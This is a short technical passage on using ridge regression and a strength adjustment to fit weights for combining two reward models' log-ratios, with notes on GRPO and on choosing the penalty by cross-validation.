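Ridge regression shrinks the poorly determined direction most. With $\lambda = 10$, it multiplies the fitted difference by 1/11 and the fitted sum by 0.95, which turns 1.91 and −0.91 into about 0.60 and 0.35. But it would also shrink a real difference, turning true weights of 1 and −1 into about 0.09 and −0.09.

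The strength adjustment would then enlarge them again. For two log-ratios with a correlation of 0.99 and opposite weights of equal size, $\gamma$ is about 14, so the final weights would be about 7 and −7. This may be a fair prediction of GRPO, which magnifies small reward differences in the same way, but the adjustment also magnifies any error in the two models.

Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, as Hamidieh and colleagues did for combined rewards, balances these risks only if the calibration set contains responses on which the two models clearly differ. A developer who expects a negative weight should collect such responses, for example long and short answers that are equally helpful.
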